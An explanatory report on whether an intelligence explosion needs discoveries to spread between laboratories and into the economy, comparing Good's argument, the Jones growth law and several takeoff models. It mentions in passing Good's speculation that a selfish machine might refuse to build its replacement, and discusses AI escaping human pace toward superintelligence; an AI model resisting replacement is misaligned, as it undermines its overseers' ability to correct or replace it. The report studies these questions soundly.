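# Does an Intelligence Explosion Require Discoveries to Spread Quickly, or Only One System That Improves Itself?

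## What is an intelligence explosion, and what would have to spread?

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration in the progress of artificial intelligence, caused by AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. The idea dates from the late 1950s. It has since become a practical concern, because the companies that build the most advanced systems now use those systems to do much of their own research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from one such company, Anthropic. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026.

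An intelligence explosion can be pictured as a single machine improving itself in a closed building. It can also be pictured as a faster version of how science usually works, with many groups building on each other's results, which would seem to require discoveries to spread quickly. Choosing between these pictures requires specifying what has to spread, and to whom.

### Good's chain of machines

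The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic account of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) interprets this passage as describing a chain of systems, each of which creates a successor better than itself at intellectual work, including AI research.

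Good had been working towards this idea for some years. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) described a good enough machine designing a better one. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he imagined people educating a machine, teaching it how it was built, and asking it for a "far more economical and larger" design. He also saw that a selfish machine might not want to build its replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing. The argument is much the same for one self-improving system as for a line of successors, and Ord counts both as recursive self-improvement.

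Each step in the chain involves only a machine and its successor. The argument has no premise about who else owns such machines or what the rest of the world does with them. Separately, Good thought it desirable to eventually have only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations. He supposed that if America and Russia each built one first, the two machines would decide to connect to each other.

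The weak point in Good's claim is the word "unquestionably". Even if each machine can build a better one, the improvements may be small or slow to arrive. If every machine improved on its maker by half as much as its maker had improved on its predecessor, the chain could go on forever and the total gain would still stay below a fixed limit. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object to Good's word in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* because ideas may become harder to find, or a scarce input may hold up the loop. An editor of the 1962 volume had raised a similar doubt in a note to Good's essay, suggesting that some scientific problems might stay intractable for a very long time even for a very good artificial intelligence.

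### One discovery, three ways to spread

Suppose a laboratory (here meaning a company that builds frontier AI) finds a training method that halves the computation needed to reach a given capability. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency, A, as the inverse of that computation, so the discovery doubles A. Gains of this size are common. By their figures, better algorithms cut the cost of matching GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which is between nine and ten halvings, or one about every nine months.

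The laboratory can use the method in the research that produced it. It trains its next model with the method, gets a more capable model for the same money, and sets that model to work on finding the next method. Chan and colleagues expect that a developer can put improved AI back into its own research "almost immediately", while better chips have to wait for manufacturing and construction that take years. A large training run can still take three months or more. Cunningham and colleagues point out that slow diffusion or regulation could also keep human researchers in their jobs after AI can match them at equal cost. But this kind of diffusion can be complete without anyone outside the laboratory learning of the method.

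The method can also reach a rival laboratory. This spillover may happen through a published paper, an employee who changes jobs, a leak, or the rival's own engineers working out what the first laboratory did. The rival's A then doubles as well. The rival could also gain without learning the method, by paying for access to the resulting model and using it for research. The first laboratory can still take its next step if none of this happens. These routes affect the gap between the two laboratories and whether the rival's later discoveries might eventually help the first.

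Adoption is the spread of a capability into the economy. A hospital, for example, needs a product that a training method has made better or cheaper, not the method itself. The product might be a model that drafts discharge notes or checks scans. Before it can affect patients, someone has to buy it, connect it to the hospital's records, satisfy the regulator and persuade the doctors to use it.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, then is deployed in widely used products, and then has measurable effects on society. The gaps between stages can be long. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Sarma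 and colleagues doubt that AI must follow the same timetable, because software travels over existing networks and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Their stages follow a single path from laboratory to society, so they fit the hospital case well but not the other two. A laboratory can use a capability heavily in its own research, or lose it to a rival, before the capability is deployed in widely used products.

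### Capability and output

People who argue about how fast AI will "take off" often mean different quantities. Some mean AI capability, which is what the systems can do, while others mean economic output, which is what the world produces. A capability adds to economic output only if someone uses it.

Cunningham and colleagues show this difference in a causal diagram. In their core feedback loop, better algorithms raise AI capability, which speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. A separate arrow runs from capability to economic output, but the loop does not need it. In the running example, the laboratory could go round the loop many times before the hospital signed a contract. Growth in capability therefore seems to require only that discoveries feed back into the developer's own research, whereas growth in output requires adoption. Neither strictly requires spillover, although it affects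 how many developers take part and may well affect the speed.

The first of two complications is money. Output can pay for more chips and data, which raise capability in turn, so Cunningham and colleagues add economic loops to their model. When they set the effect of capability on output to zero, the condition for acceleration reduces to the one for the core loop alone. Output in these loops can mean the revenue of a single AI company as well as a country's GDP. A laboratory with a few thousand rich customers might therefore pay for its next data centre even if GDP barely changes. Even revenue can come later, because most of the money that laboratories spend comes from outside investors betting on what the systems will do.

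The second complication is that an acceleration could be limited to narrow capability. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which matters to the wider economy. The laboratory's models might become very good at finding training methods but hardly any better at the hospital's work, in which case fast adoption would bring little benefit. Cunningham and colleagues call this division a strong simplification, and they think progress on narrow tasks may eventually carry over to tasks that are harder to check.

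### The growth law

Most of the mathematical work starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces new ideas. Applied to AI software it reads:

growth rate of A = c · L^λ · A^(−β)

A is software efficiency, L is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast; if it is 0.5, only about 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate the same team can achieve.

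With a fixed number of human researchers and β above zero, A keeps rising, but each further 1% increase takes longer than the last. Steady growth therefore needs a growing research force. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have indeed needed ever more research to keep improving at the same pace.

The ratio r = λ/β measures the returns to research effort. If a laboratory raises its research effort by 1 per cent and holds it there, progress speeds up for a while and then falls back as the easier ideas run out, and A ends up about r per cent higher than it would have been. If research effort instead grows by 10 per cent a year, the annual growth rate of A settles at about r times 10 per cent.

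Now let AI do all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. Putting L = kA into the growth law, with k a constant set by the chips, gives:

growth rate of A = c · k^λ · A^(λ−β)

The growth rate now depends on A alone. If λ is greater than β, that is, if r is greater than 1, every improvement raises the growth rate and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows, and if r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant.

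*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two AI researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen. Two researchers need three months for the six, and four researchers need four and a half months for the eighteen, so progress fizzles out even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish them in a month and a half. If the number of papers required keeps growing by half each time, every doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but r in the growth law is about 0.6 in the first and 1.7 in the second.

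Papers define r differently. Ord uses it for the exponent on A, 1 + λ − β, in the equation for the absolute increase in A per unit of time. His r is not the same number as the ratio λ/β, although both pass 1 at the same point. The threshold assumes full automation of research. For the period when people still do part of the research, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the return to research by how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency and by how much research effort rises with capability, so a high return to research will not produce acceleration if better models add little to research effort.

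L = kA is the step most open to doubt. It is straightforward for a discovery that reduces the compute needed to run models, but the method in the running example reduces the compute needed to train them. That gives the laboratory a better model rather than more copies of the old one, so Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the gain, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Ord objects that a model of efficiency describes an explosion of labour and leaves out intelligence. He allows that it may work as a lower bound, since AI researchers could also spend their time making AI smarter.

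This derivation doesn't include the rival or the hospital. Improvements have to reach only the laboratory's own AI researchers, and under L = kA they do so immediately. Given those assumptions, the outcome depends on r. Estimates of r from historical data are around 1 or above, with wide uncertainty.

### Two meanings of "explosion"

Researchers who agree on this algebra can still disagree about whether an explosion is likely, because they define it differently. Chan and colleagues mean a dramatic acceleration, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less, though they admit that a precise test is hard to write down. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, and use "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. Eth and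 Davidson study a "software intelligence explosion", in which progress accelerates while hardware stays constant.

In a note to the 1962 essay, Good explained that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". From here on, this report uses the term as Chan and colleagues do, in a sense that is close to Good's and does not imply infinite growth. Growth does become infinite in the simple model, where infinitely many doublings in Eth and Davidson's faster case fit inside eight months, but Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen in reality.

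A future can meet one definition but not the other. If AI progress became ten times faster, stayed that fast for two years and then leveled off, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks during those two years. Chan and colleagues would call this an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't meet Cunningham and colleagues' definition because capability stays finite. So even if it's correct that some delay keeps growth finite, twenty years of progress at today's pace could still happen in two.

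## Do takeoff models assume that a breakthrough is available everywhere at once?

One objection to mathematical models of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, is that they assume a breakthrough takes effect everywhere as soon as someone makes it. Real discoveries spread slowly, and hospitals take years to change their software. A model that leaves out these delays might predict an explosion that the real world is too slow to produce. The objection applies to some models much more than others, mainly because they track different things. Some simulate the world economy, some follow a single company, and some use one number for the level of AI software without specifying whose software it is.

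### Models of the world economy

Tom Davidson's compute-centric model, which the funder Open Philanthropy published in 2023, starts from AI that could automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. It estimates how long AI would then take to become able to automate all of them. Its main quantity is effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the quality of the software. For the largest AI training run in the world:

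effective compute = software quality × computation per dollar × dollars spent

At each step, the model calculates effective compute and converts it into the share of tasks that AI can perform. AI then takes over roughly that share of the work in software research, chip research and the production of goods and services, provided there are enough chips to run it. Progress in software and chips raises effective compute at the next step, and so does higher production, because a richer world spends more on chips. Davidson's best guess is that training an AI to do every cognitive task requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one to do a fifth of them. With his other best guesses, this increase takes about five years in the model. It takes about twelve if human investment alone drives progress, with no help from AI.

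This model uses one value of software quality for the whole world, so when a laboratory finds a way to halve its training costs, a rival's research becomes more efficient at the same moment. A hospital also benefits immediately, because the model assumes that the whole economy starts doing whatever the largest training run makes possible.

Davidson lists instant adoption among his model's limitations, writing that it "ignores lags between developing and deploying AIs". He expects those lags to be small in AI research and chip production, which face fewer regulations and have no customers who might distrust the AI. He expects them to matter elsewhere, so he concludes that the model's growth rates for world output are too high. Across his simulations, the median doubling time of world output falls from 21 years a decade before full automation to 2.4 years two years before it and 0.7 years one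 year before it.

It is harder to say how much this weakens the main forecast, which is about what AI could "readily" automate. A task counts if automating it would be profitable and organisations could finish the necessary changes within a year by making them a priority. The hospital's tasks can therefore count even if the hospital has not bought any AI. But the simulated economy uses the AI immediately, and the extra output pays for more chips, so slower adoption would also delay the capability milestones. Davidson expects takeoff to take about 30 per cent longer than in the simulations because of lags in using AI for AI research, slow movement of workers between jobs, and work the model leaves out, such as gathering data.

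Davidson also separates the takeoff of capabilities from the takeoff of their impact, and mostly expects the impact to be slower. There may therefore be little economic warning. He thinks the time between AI actually adding $10 trillion a year to world output and AI that could kill everyone may be many years shorter than in the model, and that the dangerous AI might even come first.

Many AI researchers seem to expect adoption to take a very long time. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median for full automation of labour, which also requires deployment, was 2116. Question wording can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years, which is too little to explain the 69-year gap.

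*GATE* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, has a similar structure to Davidson's model but puts more weight on the economy. An imaginary planner decides how much of the world's output to consume and how much to invest in chips, AI research and other capital. The model's outputs include gross world product, the size of the largest training run and the share of tasks that AI has automated. The planner owns all knowledge about software and hardware, so no developer can keep a discovery from the others. Epoch AI acknowledges that this leaves out market structure. The model can't show a firm holding back a capability or rushing to release it because of competition.

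GATE includes some features that can slow a takeoff. Expanding the stock of chips or other capital quickly costs disproportionately more than expanding it slowly, which limits how fast the planner can put AI to work. An optional add-on makes the planner unsure how much computation automation will require, which tends to delay investment. Another add-on treats research spillovers as an incentive problem. Developers in a real market may do too little research because they can't capture all its benefits, so the add-on lets the user reduce investment. The planner then funds less research, but each finished discovery is still available to the whole world.

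None of these brakes represents customers' slowness to buy or regulators' slowness to approve. Epoch AI says it may later add rules that protect the jobs of lawyers and judges. Leaving out these delays doesn't necessarily make GATE too fast overall, because the model also leaves out AI's effect on research outside AI, which Epoch AI thinks could make the model's economic estimates too conservative.

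Adoption matters more in GATE than in Davidson's model because AI speeds up research in GATE by growing the economy. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, point out that software research in GATE depends on investment out of world output, whereas Davidson lets better software contribute directly to further research. They prefer Davidson's approach and note that Epoch AI's approach in GATE makes takeoff less aggressive. In GATE, the hospital's extra output helps pay for the next training method, so rapid adoption speeds up AI progress as well as economic growth.

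### Models of one leading developer

Kokotajlo and Lifland's own forecast is narrower and estimates only how long the leading developer would need to get from a "superhuman coder" to artificial superintelligence with no increase in training compute. It accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. A superhuman coder does the coding for AI research as well as the company's best engineer, but much faster and in many copies. Artificial superintelligence is far better than the best human at every cognitive task.

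For each stage, the forecast estimates how many years people would need without AI and how much AI would speed them up, which it calls the progress multiplier. If the multiplier is 5, a week of research on algorithms with AI achieves as much as five weeks without it. Going from an AI that matches the best human researcher to one that is vastly better would take a median estimate of 19 years of unassisted work. The multiplier rises from 25 to 250 during this stage, so it takes about four months. In the median forecast, a superhuman coder in March 2027 leads to superintelligence in April 2028, though the 80 per cent interval runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

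Kokotajlo and Lifland define the multiplier for "the leading AGI project", and an appendix explains that calculating it for another company means using that company's latest AI systems, not those of OpenBrain, the leader. A breakthrough at the leader therefore doesn't raise a rival's multiplier. Within a company, advances spread quickly in their account, because they think a developer can use improved algorithms almost immediately to train better AI. Even so, they estimate that superhuman coders would speed up coding about a hundredfold but research as a whole only fivefold, since the company would still have to wait for experiments and for people to interpret the results.

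The scenario puts the other companies three to nine months behind OpenBrain. If a rival stayed nine months behind the median forecast, it would get its superhuman coder in December 2027, a month after the leader had an AI researcher vastly better than any human. The forecast therefore doesn't assume that breakthroughs spread instantly between developers, and the lag could last most of its one-year takeoff.

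The forecast's estimate of the unassisted time for the first stage assumes that "humanity" does the work with a fixed population of researchers, although the multiplier refers to a single project. If the estimate covers everyone in the field, it includes discoveries that other developers would make, so the forecast still includes some spillover. This may just be loose wording. The 80 per cent interval for that stage is also wide, from one and a half to ten years (leaving aside a 15 per cent chance that it takes no time at all), so the difference might not matter much.

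The successor to this forecast, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), also focuses on one developer. Its inputs include projections of the leading developer's computing power and staff, and its main output is how far AI can automate and accelerate AI software research. AI first automates coding, then gets better at "research taste", the ability to choose directions and experiments well and learn from the results. Once AI does all the research, the fastest takeoffs usually happen when research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In the median case with Lifland's parameters, taste doesn't improve that fast, and if it were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's boost to research would take 20 per cent longer than the last. In 38 per cent of simulations, the doublings get shorter.

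The model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy. Lifland thinks this makes its takeoff too slow, because automating those things could speed up progress, even if it takes longer to have an effect than automating software research. Partly for this reason, he raises the probability of getting from fully automated coding to superintelligence within three years from the model's 43 per cent to 60 per cent. On this view, wider adoption would speed up the takeoff, but the developer doesn't need it as long as somebody keeps paying for the computing power in the projections.

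The model also doesn't determine how far ahead the leader will be. In an accompanying piece for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo expects events to unfold in much the same order as in AI 2027, but doubts that any one company will have as large a lead as OpenBrain has in that scenario. A smaller lead would greatly change the conditions around the leading developer, but the model would stay the same.

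### One variable, two readings

The simple software models are less clear about whose progress they describe. The chips in Eth and Davidson's example could belong to one laboratory, or they could be all the chips used for AI research worldwide. Similarly, in the growth law for fully automated research, software efficiency, A, and the constant set by the chips, k, could refer to one laboratory or to the whole world.

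If A is one laboratory's software, k depends on that laboratory's chips, and a discovery only has to reach the AI researchers running on them. If A is the whole field's software, k depends on everyone's chips, and a discovery in one laboratory has to improve the AI researchers in all the others immediately. The value of k affects how fast A grows but not the returns to research effort, r, so the condition for acceleration is the same in both cases.

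The same graph of A can describe very different outcomes, depending on whether A belongs to one laboratory or to the whole field. Suppose A rises eightfold in a year. If A belongs to one laboratory, and a rival with the same number of chips has made no progress, the first laboratory now has eight times the rival's AI research workforce. This is a local explosion, in which one developer far outpaces the rest of the world. If A belongs to the field, both laboratories have eight times the workforce they had before and neither is ahead, which is a distributed explosion.

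*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project that maps disagreements about AI risk, reports that the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion. But Yudkowsky expects advanced capabilities to be concentrated in one or a few systems, while Christiano expects many systems of comparable power. The project's own model treats whether an explosion happens and whether capabilities end up distributed as separate questions. Its treatment of adoption is less careful, because it assumes that if there is an explosion, economic growth speeds up along with capabilities, with each doubling of output taking less time than the last.

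Even on the one-laboratory reading, some spillover may be included in the estimate of r. As Kokotajlo and Lifland describe it, Davidson mainly estimates r from efficiency gains, such as how much less computation the algorithms of 2025 need to match the AI systems of 2015. Over those ten years, developers read one another's papers and hired one another's staff. A laboratory that had to rely on its own discoveries might find progress harder than they did. The record can't show whether it would, because no leading laboratory worked in isolation.

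Kokotajlo's earlier simulation of technological progress has the same ambiguity. It represents AI as a varied collection of skills and tools, and takeoff can begin before AI reaches human level. Growth can become explosive even with a fixed budget and a fixed number of scientists, which surprised Kokotajlo, who had thought that economic feedback explained past acceleration. This is some evidence that an explosion doesn't need economic growth, at least in principle. But the simulation can't show whether an explosion needs spillover, because it tracks the progress of civilisation as a whole, which everyone shares. Kokotajlo acknowledges that it can't distinguish a local takeoff from a distributed one.

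### Which models the objection fits

| Model | Whose progress? | Does a discovery reach all researchers at once? | Does it reach all users at once? | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-centric model, 2023 (Open Philanthropy) | The world economy | Yes | Yes, if there are enough chips | Years from 20 to 100 per cent of tasks; world output |
| GATE (Epoch AI) | The world economy, under one planner | Yes | Partly; building capital takes time, but nobody hesitates to adopt | World output; largest training run; share of tasks automated |
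| AI 2027 forecast (Kokotajlo and Lifland) | The leading developer | Only inside that developer | Not modelled | Dates of capability milestones |
| AI Futures Model (AI Futures Project) | The leading developer | Only inside that developer | Not modelled | AI's ability to automate and speed up AI research |
| Software model (Eth and Davidson) | One laboratory or the whole field | Only if A stands for the whole field | Not modelled | Whether software progress accelerates on fixed hardware |
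| Kokotajlo's simulation | Civilisation as a whole | Yes | No separate adoption step | Pace of technological progress |

Davidson's 2023 model assumes instant diffusion, both between developers and in adoption. GATE assumes it between developers, but only partly in adoption. The AI 2027 forecast and the AI Futures Model don't assume it, because they require discoveries to spread only within the leading developer. A better question about those two is whether feedback within that developer is as quick and strong as they assume. Eth and Davidson's model assumes instant diffusion only if it is used to predict the progress of the whole field.

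The models most open to the objection are also not the best guides to the explosion itself. The AI Futures Project notes that neither Davidson nor Epoch AI claims that their model is meant to handle the period after AI research is fully automated well. Davidson expects AI to go from human level to superintelligence in less than a year, mainly because of better software. He estimates that AI able to do every cognitive task would raise research effort on software more than tenfold, at a time when software efficiency was already doubling about once a year. That extra effort doesn't depend on adoption in the rest of the economy.

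The distinction also matters for testing the models. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent researchers compare the predictions of influential takeoff models with what happens. Slow growth in world output would count against the growth rates in Davidson's model, which he already considers too high. It would be only weak evidence against the AI Futures Model, because AI could be speeding up research inside a leading company long before economic growth increased. The companies can best measure that speed-up, but Sarma and colleagues warn that competition may make them reluctant to share the results.

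## Is the feedback inside one laboratory strong enough?

A laboratory that gets no new ideas, staff or chips from outside can still speed up its progress if each improvement in its AI adds enough research effort to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Several groups have estimated the strength of this feedback from data on past AI progress. Some of their estimates are high enough for progress to speed up, and others are too low.

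### What past research suggests about r

Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if the returns to research effort, r, exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three subfields of AI: computer vision, language models, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They measured research effort by the number of papers in each subfield, and results by estimates of how fast software efficiency had grown.

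The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but only the 90 per cent interval for language models, 1.1 to 3.2, lies entirely above 1. The intervals for computer vision (0.7 to 2.1) and reinforcement learning (0.4 to 2.7) include values below 1.

Chan and colleagues used these results to calculate how quickly progress would speed up after full automation. Averaged across the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^0.39. Each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 31 per cent, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. Progress becomes ten times faster after about eight and a half doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, in line with recent software progress, they take about a year and a half in total.

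This requires r to stay at these levels while software becomes about 360 times as efficient. The result also depends on the separate values of λ and β, which the data determine less precisely than their ratio. A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, and Ho and Whitfill consider exponents above 1 unrealistic. If both exponents were half as large, r would be the same but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months. On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any sudden jump when AI first takes over the research.

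These estimates describe whole subfields, not a single laboratory. Ho and Whitfill also tried an estimate based on OpenAI alone, using figures from 2022 to 2025. Each year, its staff grew about 2.3-fold and its computing budget about 3.7-fold, while the software efficiency of language models roughly tripled. If compute gets two thirds of the weight, these figures imply an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold. But this estimate compares one company's effort with efficiency gains that other researchers helped to produce.

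The historical record is also an imperfect guide to a laboratory with fixed chips, because the supply of chips grew quickly throughout the period. Some methods help a lot in large training runs and very little in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by training compute, after which further discoveries don't help until the laboratory gets more chips. But they also suggest that laboratories may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to have more compute, and that a laboratory without that prospect might look for ways to get more out of small runs. Chan and colleagues add that most estimates of r leave out improvements made after the main training run, so the true value could be higher.

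### The 15 per cent threshold

While people still do part of the research, r is only one of the three elasticities that Cunningham and colleagues multiply. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1 per cent change in another. Progress accelerates without outside help if:

return to research × effort gained from capability × capability gained from algorithms > 1

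Suppose a laboratory's algorithms improve by 1 per cent. Its next model is a little more capable, so the researchers who use it get more done, and their extra work eventually improves the algorithms again. If this second improvement is bigger than 1 per cent, each round adds more than the one before.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and the computing power for experiments have all roughly tripled each year. Doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. With a return of 1, research effort has to double every time efficiency doubles to keep the growth rate steady, so a model that scores 4.5 points higher has to double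 the laboratory's research effort, which is about 15 per cent per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make the company's research 15 per cent more productive.

The estimate of how much each point has raised productivity comes from a staff survey. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

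Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also point out that research as a whole speeds up less than the human tasks AI helps with. However, 9 per cent is an average, and recent points have probably been worth more than early ones. If the entire fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have been worth about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold.

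The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, rather than threefold, when every stage of development is included. That figure would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, and the current loop would pass it. In the other direction, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing faster than the calculation assumes, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. The calibration is therefore weak evidence that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, and a poor guide to next year's models.

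It does help explain how r could be above 1 without progress accelerating on its own today. At 9 per cent per point, a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms adds about 0.6 per cent to research effort. In the growth law for full automation, the same improvement adds 1 per cent. If r is 1.5, multiplying it by these percentages would give about 0.9 now and 1.5 after full automation.

### Chips for experiments

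Both calculations could be too generous if researchers need more experiments as well as more ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, which is how easily labour can replace compute. If it is above 1, enough researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, for instance by designing experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress however many researchers the laboratory has.

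One study examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of compute and staff as the relative prices changed. It used 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Two ways of analyzing the data gave opposite answers.

In the first version, the laboratory combines labour with raw compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that wages became a smaller share of their spending. Buyers behave this way when one input can easily replace another, and the estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58. The second version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still shifted their spending away from staff, which suggests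 that they had no good replacement for experiments. The estimate is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for the same company and year, with about 90 per cent of research and development compute going to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. The first estimate is fragile too, because it fell to 0.89, below the threshold, when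 Whitfill and Wu priced compute in another way.

Ho and Whitfill consider a middle case, with an elasticity of exactly 1 and compute making up two thirds of research costs, a share they base on OpenAI's 2024 budget. If AI multiplies the labour but the number of chips stays fixed, r has to be divided by three. All their estimates then fall to between about 0.4 and 0.6, below the threshold of 1 for an explosion.

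One reply is that laboratories can learn from smaller experiments. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, and more research might improve these predictions. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, a single improvement doesn't change the condition for an explosion, so AI would have to keep making the predictions better. Another reply, from Eth and Davidson, is that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. That doesn't help in the second model either, because better algorithms also raise the effective size of the largest models, and the experiments have to grow with them.

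A third reply is that compute is a bottleneck but may not limit software progress until it is already much faster. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a version of the formula with an elasticity of about 0.83, in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. That limit rules out self-sustaining acceleration, but a year of progress at today's pace would take only 12 days. The limit is very sensitive to the elasticity, and at 0.5, with equal weights on compute and labour, the speed-up would be at most twofold. Whether compute would prevent an explosion or only end one therefore depends on the elasticity, which the available data barely constrain.

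### How many researchers can work at once

Full automation would give a laboratory the equivalent of far more researchers than the thousands that frontier companies employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, per day. Dividing this by the number of tokens a model uses to do one day of human research gives the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as current systems.

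It isn't obvious what a laboratory would do with so many researchers. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Under the usual growth law, however, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast whenever λ is above zero.

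Trammell adds a limit in the form of "parallelization technology", meaning the tools and methods that let researchers divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. Software that manages teams of AI agents is one example. Effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them all at once. What happens after full automation then depends on how fast this technology improves:

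- If it improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the limit doesn't matter and the usual condition on r applies.
- If it improves more slowly than research inputs grow but faster than the technology that the researchers are working on, an explosion still happens, only more slowly.
- If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

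In this model, an explosion on fixed inputs still requires an r above 1, but that is no longer enough. The missing number probably can't be estimated from historical data because, in Trammell's view, a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint.

Unlike people, new copies of an AI researcher can start with everything the existing copies know, and they can share code and experimental records without years of training. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time jump in how many AI researchers can usefully work together. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, which makes additional copies less useful, although developers may eventually be able to make them more varied. Some steps, such as those within a training run, still have to happen in order.

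The limit applies to the number of researchers, so another way to get past it is to improve each researcher. An AI that chooses more promising experiments can make faster progress without a larger team. Trammell's argument is strongest against models, such as the simple growth law, in which AI improves research mainly by adding copies.

### More copies and more able systems

Some direct evidence suggests that more AI effort is a poor substitute for better AI. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The agents' results come from a single run on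 one task, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) builds this difference into a model. The usual growth law implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than one of the field's best researchers, which Tadepalli finds implausible. The model separates efficiency, the amount of research AI produces per unit of compute on the tasks it can do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do.

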